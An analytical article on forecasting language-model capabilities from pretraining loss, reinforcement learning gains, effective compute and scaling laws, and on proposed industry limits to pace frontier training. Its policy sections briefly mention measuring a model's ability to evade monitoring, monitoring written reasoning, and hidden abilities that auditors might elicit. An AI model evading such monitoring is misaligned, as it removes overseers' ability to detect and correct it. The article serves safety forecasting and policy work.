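Anthropic published its own curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Jared Kaplan led the 2020 study that popularized scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model.

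Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. According to METR, as reported by Techkoll, this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's had kept falling. Extending Anthropic's old trend would therefore probably have produced a smaller forecast error than extending OpenAI's.

The two companies measure loss on different code, so their losses are not comparable. Comparing slopes is safer, but a slope still depends on the text and the tokenizer. It is safest to compare each company's recent rate of improvement with its own earlier rate.

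Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and says developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries to solve problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. Even an exactly correct loss forecast therefore leaves out everything the model gains from RL.

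### Different capabilities at equal loss

Researchers often compare models across many benchmarks using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI. The index uses published scores to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so a model can get an ECI score even if it has results on only some of the benchmarks. As with IQ, the size of a point depends on the statistical model, so ten points need not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

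Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these scores from Kaplan's article:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

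GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. A curve fitted to models like GPT-4o, which answer without a long chain of reasoning, would have predicted no improvement. It would also have ranked GPT-4.5 above o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher.

GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, a 22-point gain would require the loss to fall by about 0.06, which would have taken almost three years on OpenAI's old trend. Two models are a weak basis for estimating how scores change with loss, especially since they may also have been trained differently after pretraining.

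The 2026 figures are puzzling. By the same calculation, the fall of about 0.12 in OpenAI's loss from February to November would be worth about 40 ECI points. Epoch AI puts the normal progress of the best models at 16.6 points a year, or about 12 in nine months. Yet neither the ECI nor METR's capability index shows a break in trend when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster.

Researchers at METR suggested a possible explanation in a December 5 note, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason before answering, and progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. Both indices let models use output tokens flexibly, and OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on a better base model to different degrees over time. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

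The timing of the breaks is consistent with it:

| Developer | Measure | When it began to improve faster | How much faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ECI | Mid to late 2024 | About 2 times |
| Anthropic | ECI | Late 2025 | About 2 times |
| OpenAI | Pretraining loss | February 2026 | 4 to 10 times |
| Anthropic | Pretraining loss | During 2026 | Unclear |

The two ECI rows come from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024. nostalgebraist points out that each company's speed doubled once, at different times, and asks whether Anthropic's doubling was simply the gain from RL on reasoning, arriving a year later than OpenAI's. Nobody had attributed OpenAI's 2024 doubling to AI agents, which were not yet good enough. If RL does explain Anthropic's doubling, METR's figure of a 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic is weaker evidence of AI-assisted research than it seems.

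Whether the 2024 acceleration appears also depends on the test. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, starting at about the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL has not focused on such restricted conditions.

OpenAI's capability scores began rising faster in 2024, while its loss was nearly flat. In 2026 its loss began falling faster, without a matching change in the scores. A capability forecast based on loss would have predicted too little progress in 2024 and probably too much in 2026. Extending the ECI trend would have worked better in 2026, but a trend fitted before the 2024 break would have predicted only about half the yearly gain that followed.

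### The yearly drift in open models

Ivanov tried to separate the gain from lower loss and the gain from everything else. His 19 open-weight reasoning models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. He fitted

ECI = a + b × (loss of the base model) + c × (release date)

The constant c, the yearly rise in a model's ECI at the same loss, came to 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so models at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (interval 35% to 75%).

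A forecaster who perfectly predicts a model's loss two years ahead, but converts that loss to a score with today's curve, would therefore underestimate the score by about 14 points. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 would add to that error, because every model in Ivanov's sample was already a reasoning model.

Post-training may account for only part of the 6.9 points. The release date reflects everything besides the loss that changed over those 18 months, including the mixture of pretraining data and the amount of text written by stronger models, both of which can shift the loss-to-task curve. Ivanov also warns that the result may not hold for closed frontier models. Some more drastic variations, such as using models from only one developer, changed the estimate more, though 52% stayed within their error bars.

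### Limits on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to support a proposal that developers agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Perplexity rises and falls with the loss. Developers would not cross these limits until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In the same passage, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki also predicts further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70.

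The break in the trend makes it hard to say when such a limit would take effect. From 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about five or six months at its 2026 rate, or about three years at its earlier rate. It is also not possible to tell from the loss which abilities will appear. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which capabilities would arrive at which point on OpenAI's scale.

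Any limit on loss weakens over time because capability at a given loss keeps rising. If Ivanov's estimate applies to the frontier, such a limit can at most halve the speed of progress. Models subject to it would still gain about 14 ECI points in two years, roughly what the best open models now gain in one. They might gain more, because developers would move people and compute from pretraining to post-training. Kaplan expects the same shift and thinks RL could be the more dangerous way to make progress. To hold capability constant, the agreement would have to raise the lowest permitted loss by about 0.02 each year, based on the rough relationship between loss and capability in GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

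Developers could also change the loss without changing the model's abilities much. Kaplan lists this as another drawback, since the training set-up and evaluation format both affect the loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that the line between cheating and ordinary research may be unclear. A company might train its models to predict several tokens at once or to fill in gaps, which would make next-token loss a less reliable measure of their abilities. Auditors could read the training code and data, and give a model some extra training to bring out hidden abilities.

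The problem of comparing companies is easier to fix. Davidmanheim objects that a limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's, because of Anthropic's tokenizer. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could quite easily build a shared test set.

Larsen and colleagues are more worried about improvements that developers discover but don't use. If the agreement limits the loss of finished models while research on recipes continues, a company that later leaves could apply all the unused improvements in one run. According to gw, OpenAI's loss fell so fast in 2026 for a similar reason. A long pause under a loss limit could therefore end with another sudden break in the loss trend, and outsiders who saw only the curve for released models would again forecast far too little progress. Larsen and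 colleagues still favour the proposal because it would slow development for a time and give the industry a standard to improve, but they would rather limit algorithmic research too. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thinks loss is a bad basis for limits and would cap compute instead.

Kaplan instead proposes combining several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to share data on these with OpenAI and others. A measure of overall capability would reflect the difference between GPT-4o and o3, which a loss limit would not. But developers can measure overall capability only once the model exists. To forecast it before then, they need a loss-to-task curve that accounts for the later stages of training.

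## Forecasting when the recipe is expected to change

A developer that expects to change its recipe can wait and refit the curves, correct the old curve, learn from other developers' models, or look for a signal in small models that still holds after the change. Each approach leaves some error, so a forecaster also has to decide how much to widen the forecast's interval.

### A new ladder for the final recipe

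The most reliable remedy is to train new proxy runs on the recipe that the target will use. These runs use little compute compared with the target. Marin's ladder, for example, took about 1% of the compute planned for its 535B model. The project's registered loss forecasts for its finished runs were all within about 1% of the actual losses.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding-model company Magic, describes four models trained with one recipe, using roughly 10^21 to 10^24 FLOPs. The third cost about $0.5 million and the fourth, with ten times the compute, about $4 million. At a similar price per FLOP, the two smallest would have cost about $5,000 and $50,000. A developer can therefore save most of the money by skipping the largest run, but then has to extrapolate ten times further in compute.

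Magic found that many recipe changes that improve tiny models don't improve big ones, so a ladder of test runs on only tiny models could lead a developer to adopt the wrong recipe.

When a developer forecasts a year ahead, part of the recipe doesn't exist yet, so the developer can only train a ladder on today's recipe and treat the result as a floor, as Marin did for its 535B run.

### Effective compute

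Instead of training a full ladder, a developer can measure how much each change helps and keep using the old curve. If the new recipe has a compute multiplier of m, a run with compute C should reach the loss that the old recipe would reach with m times as much:

L_new(C) = L_old(m × C)

The product m × C is the run's effective compute. A run with three times the compute of its predecessor and a recipe three times as efficient has nine times the effective compute.

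Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) used effective compute to help decide when a model needed thorough testing for dangerous capabilities. The company had to do this testing if the model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested, which meant that it had at least four times the effective compute or that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. In the earlier worked example, a fourfold increase in effective compute would raise the score from 62.5% to about 75%.

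Anthropic used effective compute to decide when to test a model, not to predict the results. Its policy called only for "informal forecasts" of how much scores would improve before the next round. Anthropic planned to measure effective compute on code, science and other text relevant to the dangers, but said the method was an open research question. For fine-tuning, it used calendar time because it had no metric for the gains.

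The fourfold trigger is not in the current policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still listed as current in early December 2026, uses the term "effective compute" only in its history of past changes. The company now publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a "significantly more capable" model, which the policy does not define numerically. A footnote about AI speeding up AI research still combines growth in compute and algorithmic efficiency. If each normally grows threefold, for a ninefold "effective scaleup", then doubling the rate of progress would mean something like an 81-fold scaleup in the same time.

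### Measured multipliers

Patel and Han measured compute multipliers for six years of public progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text dataset, then trained models using combinations of these recipes and datasets. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOPs, the data improvements were equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and the model improvements to multiplying it by 3.7.

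The two gains were mostly independent, since the sum of their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplying the gains gives a combined gain of about 44 times, or 1.9 times per year. Because these multipliers come from test scores, they include any shift in the loss-to-task curve, which a multiplier based on loss would exclude.

These results may not apply to large models. Patel and Han suggest that careful data selection matters most when a model has little spare capacity. A large model can absorb text of mixed quality, and strict filtering would leave so little text that the model would have to train on it dozens of times. Improvements to models may help more at scale than this experiment shows, because many prevent failures that occur only in large runs.

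Magic's multipliers are much higher, but they are self-reported. The company measured bits per byte on held-out text, fitted a curve to its four runs, and calculated how much less compute it needed to match several open models. The table shows two of these comparisons.

| Held-out text | Multiplier over DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Multiplier over Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 47 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 69 |
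| Physics papers | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 15 |

Over-training may account for part of the advantage, because it raises the compute of the open models that Magic compares itself with.

The differences between rows are more useful to forecasters than the overall level. Magic has the same advantage over both rivals on code, but on worked mathematics its advantage over one is more than eight times its advantage over the other. Applying the code multiplier of 47 to mathematical reasoning would overstate Magic's effective compute relative to Nemotron threefold, so a forecast of a particular ability needs a multiplier measured on similar text. Magic fits separate curves for 167 domains, including some it deliberately gave low priority, such as local news and sport, to see how much its choice of data hurts performance there.

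### Multipliers that depend on scale

Applying a multiplier measured in small runs to a large run assumes that the multiplier is the same at every scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* judged changes in the scaling exponents negligible because allowing for them hardly improved its fits to historical data. But later models in such data usually also used more compute, which makes it hard to distinguish methods that help equally at every scale from methods that help more at larger scales.

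Gundlach and colleagues used experiments to separate them. They started from that paper's estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, their tests and a survey of other studies accounted for less than a 100-fold gain. They could explain a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM by extrapolating their curves to 2023 levels of compute. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and the switch from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's contributed a factor of 3.7. Together they made up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale, and both bring larger gains in larger runs.

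The measured rate of progress therefore depends on the reference model. If developers had adopted the transformer in 2017 and then only increased compute, their efficiency relative to the LSTM would still have grown every year, because the transformer's advantage grows with compute. There would have been no gain relative to the 2017 transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly argues that much of the measured gain may come from scaling up a few changes, and that better data may explain most of the progress in software.

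In the standard model, capability depends on the product of algorithmic efficiency and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls this model misspecified and describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. A developer could then make a large algorithmic advance and see little benefit until it built a bigger cluster.

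Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that frequent measurement keeps the error small. He is writing about AI systems rapidly improving AI software while hardware barely grows, but his calculation also applies to forecasts. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOPs in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 recipe would have needed 10^26 FLOPs to match the newer model, so the multiplier is 3.3. The company then uses the 2026 recipe to train a model with only 10^25 FLOPs. The 2025 recipe would need 2.5 × 10^25 to match that model, so the multiplier at that scale is 2.5.

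The two answers differ by only a third because compute had only tripled. If the multiplier kept growing at that pace, a thousandfold increase in compute would increase it about sixfold. The error therefore grows with the gap in compute between the target run and the runs on which the developer measured the multiplier. A company that regularly trains models near the frontier can keep that gap small, but it is much larger for someone relying on experiments at 10^19 FLOPs.

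Davidson is guessing at how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the data. His method also works only for recipes that already exist, so a developer can't learn what next year's improvements will be worth by remeasuring last year's.

### Fitting across many public models

Forecasters can also learn from the variety of recipes in published models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families and used a statistical method to combine the scores into a few underlying abilities. The first, a kind of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and the first three explained about 97%.

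Within each family, ability S rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

S = θ × log C + ν

In the researchers' scaling law, model families differ only in θ and ν, which describe how efficiently a recipe turns compute into ability. The relation between ability and performance on a harder task is the same for all families. They report that laws fitted to models weaker than GPT-3.5 accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent.

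That prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks, so it could be made only after GPT-4 was trained. The shared relation can replace a loss-to-task curve, but forecasting an unbuilt model from its compute still requires the θ and ν of its recipe. Distilled models also distort their family's line, because their compute doesn't include the teacher's.

Ruan and colleagues express each model's ability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it, which is another form of effective compute. Their published lines relating general ability to compute allow a rough comparison of recipes. At 10^23 FLOPs, Meta's older OPT family performs about as well as Llama 2 would with 0.3 times the compute, and Alibaba's first Qwen family about as well as Llama 2 would with 3.5 times. Qwen1.5's multiplier over Llama 2 falls from about 2.6 at 10^23 FLOPs to 1.8 at 10^24, so this method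 doesn't give a single multiplier for each recipe.

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, tried including the recipe in the prediction. They recorded the architecture and data of 92 open base models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, then trained a program based on decision trees to predict the models' benchmark scores. The table compares the program's average error, in percentage points, with and without the recipe.

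| Test | Size and tokens only | With recipe features |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 4.4 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| HumanEval | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| Lambada (predicting the last word of a passage) | 9.5 | 6.9 |

Across all their tests, the recipe features reduced the error by 3% to 28%. Most of the error remained, perhaps because public descriptions of a recipe leave out so much. The researchers partly made up for missing information by having each model write 5,000 to 10,000 texts from an empty prompt and sorting them into categories such as web pages and code. The share of web-like text correlated strongly (0.92) with the actual share of web pages in the training data. An outsider could use this method on an open model whose developer keeps its data mixture secret.

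The method is poorly suited to forecasting the next generation of models. Decision trees can't extend a trend beyond the range of models they were fitted to, and Liu and colleagues say their approach favours interpolation. They also excluded mixture-of-experts models, which include many of today's largest models.

### The best attainable score at a given compute

Averages across recipes may matter less to a safety team than the best result anyone can get. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimate the score that 98% of fine-tuned models stay below at each level of compute. They use thousands of open models and fit an S-shaped curve:

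boundary = y₀ + A/(1 + e^(−(a + b × log C)))

C is the compute of the base model, and the other letters are fitted parameters. At 10^24 FLOPs, the estimated boundary is 42% on GPQA, 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH test and 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

The researchers checked whether the boundary stays the same as recipes change. They divided the models into four periods between 2022 and March 2025, fitted the boundary to the models from one period and compared it with those from the next. On four of six tests, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many newer models scored above the boundary.

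This is encouraging for forecasts of knowledge tests, but it is weaker evidence than the 2-point figure suggests. That figure is a share of models, not an error in the score, so a few models with a much better recipe could score far above the boundary without changing the figure much. Averaged over all six tests, the error was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that didn't account for compute. The check also covered only levels of compute found in both periods, so it doesn't show how well the curve extrapolates to larger models.

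Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new class of recipe could raise the boundary. Their method would detect the shift only after enough such models had appeared, too late for a warning. The mathematics result shows that this can happen. Base models were far below the boundary on mathematics but already close to it on MMLU-Pro, which suggests that post-training advances had much more room to raise mathematics scores.

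### Better signals from small models

Researchers might be able to forecast more from small models if they measured something other than loss or accuracy. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the right next step in a solution. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, researchers record how well a model predicts each token of an expert's written solution. They use these predictions to calculate 80 measures, such as how often the correct token is among the model's top five guesses, with extra weight on certain tokens.

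*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea, called rBridge. A stronger model writes the solution, and each token counts in proportion to the stronger model's confidence in it. This gives crucial steps more weight than formatting. The method is meant for cases like one mathematics test, on which a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell as training went on, while larger models trained on the same data improved.

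The two methods have passed several tests, but only some of these involved a change of recipe:

| Method | What it predicted | Did the recipe change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy metrics | Order of 18 reasoning models | Yes, six model families | Rank correlation of 0.81 |
| Proxy metrics | Order of 25 training datasets | Yes, data only | Over 85% of pairs correct |
| Proxy metrics | Final accuracy of OLMo 3 7B | No, one training run | Average error of 2.4 points |
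| rBridge | Order of 25 training datasets | Yes, data only | 81% of pairs correct |
| rBridge | Scores of 13B and 32B models from a 1B model | No, one dataset | Average error of 1.3 to 1.5 points |
| rBridge | Scores of a 7B model on a second dataset | Yes, data only | Low error reported |

The strongest evidence across recipes is about ranking models. Loss on web text had a correlation of only 0.36 with the order of the 18 reasoning models, where 1 would be a perfect match. rBridge's correlation on the same task was only 0.33, so a signal that works for choosing data can fail when models also differ in architecture and post-training. The researchers chose their combination of measures using four benchmarks and some of the models, then tested it on two other benchmarks.

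For ranking the 25 datasets, the best proxy metric needed about one hundred-thousandth of the target's compute.

The forecasts of actual scores mostly kept the recipe fixed. For OLMo 3 7B, the researchers fitted a curve to the first 80,000 training steps and extrapolated to 1.4 million. Their average error was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for curves based on loss and 5.5 for curves based on compute. On ARC-Easy, however, their error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the loss-based curve. The method also needs data from the early part of the target run.

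Koh and colleagues came closest to forecasting a score across recipes. They fitted the relationship between a 1B model's rBridge score and a larger model's accuracy on one dataset, then applied it to another without refitting. If this works in general, a developer could estimate the effect of new data at 7B by training only a 1B model. But they tried only one other dataset, because each comparison required training both models on a trillion tokens. Neither method has a published test on mixture-of-experts models.

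### Widening the interval for an unknown recipe

When none of these methods can measure the new recipe, a forecaster can use past multipliers to estimate its effect. The table converts several estimates into yearly rates.

| Basis of the estimate | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests and literature at small scale, 2012–2023 | Under 100 times | Under 1.5 times |
| Public recipes and data at 10^19 FLOPs, 2019–2025 | 44 times | 1.9 times |
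| Published models, 2012–2023, after correction | About 2,200 times | 2.0 times |
| Published models, 2012–2023, as first estimated | 22,000 times | 2.5 times |

The corrected figure comes from a critique cited by Gundlach and colleagues, according to which the original estimate may be about ten times too high. Figures for frontier developers are less certain. Anthropic uses a threefold yearly gain as an illustration in its policy, and Davidson mentions rumours of tenfold gains.

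A forecaster should first raise the central forecast, because only widening the interval around the old one would treat a worse recipe as just as likely as a better one. In the earlier worked example, the old recipe gave a score of 62.5%. If recipes improve threefold a year, the central forecast for a run one year later with the same compute is 72%. A plausible range of improvement, from 1.5 to 6 times, gives scores of 66% to 78%.

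The interval also has to cover ordinary extrapolation error and a possible shift in the loss-to-task curve. Suppose that the loss forecast could be off by 1%, or 0.023, and that new data could move the curve's midpoint by 0.027 in either direction, as in the earlier example. The range of multipliers adds about 0.017. If these errors are independent, the forecaster can combine them by squaring, adding and taking the square root:

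√(0.023² + 0.027² + 0.017²) = 0.039

The forecast is then a loss of 2.273, give or take 0.039, which corresponds to scores of about 58% to 84%. A developer that had promised stronger safeguards at 70% would now have good reason to prepare them. In this example, uncertainty about the multiplier contributes least to the width of the range, and the shift in the loss-to-task curve contributes most. That shift is also the hardest to estimate from history, because researchers have published far fewer measurements of it.

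For a forecast two years ahead, the central multiplier becomes 9, and the range should be about 2.3 to 36. The range is this wide because the main uncertainty is whether the yearly rate is nearer 1.5 or 6, and an error in that rate repeats every year. If the errors were independent from year to year, the range would be about 3.4 to 24.

Outsiders need an even wider interval because they may not know how good the developer's current recipe is. Ruan and colleagues' lines for OPT and Qwen differ more than tenfold in equivalent compute at 10^23 FLOPs. Multipliers of 0.3 and 3.5 would change the 62.5% forecast to 51% and 74%, before allowing for future progress. OPT is a poor guide to a leading company's recipe, so a forecaster could reasonably raise the bottom of that range.

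Two changes produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain, so most years may bring little progress and a few may bring very large jumps. The sudden break in OpenAI's loss trend in 2026 fits that pattern. A forecast interval based on average years will be too narrow at the top, where dangerous capabilities are most likely to appear early. Forethought also considers scale-dependent algorithms weak evidence against inferring future progress from the past. For example, if developers stopped increasing compute, the small-scale rates in the table might be a better guide than the frontier ones.

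Anthropic once required a fixed margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer. It dropped the requirement in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer between current models and a danger threshold should be. If the buffer was in effective compute, recipe improvements of threefold a year would use it up in about 20 months, even if the company never trained a larger model.
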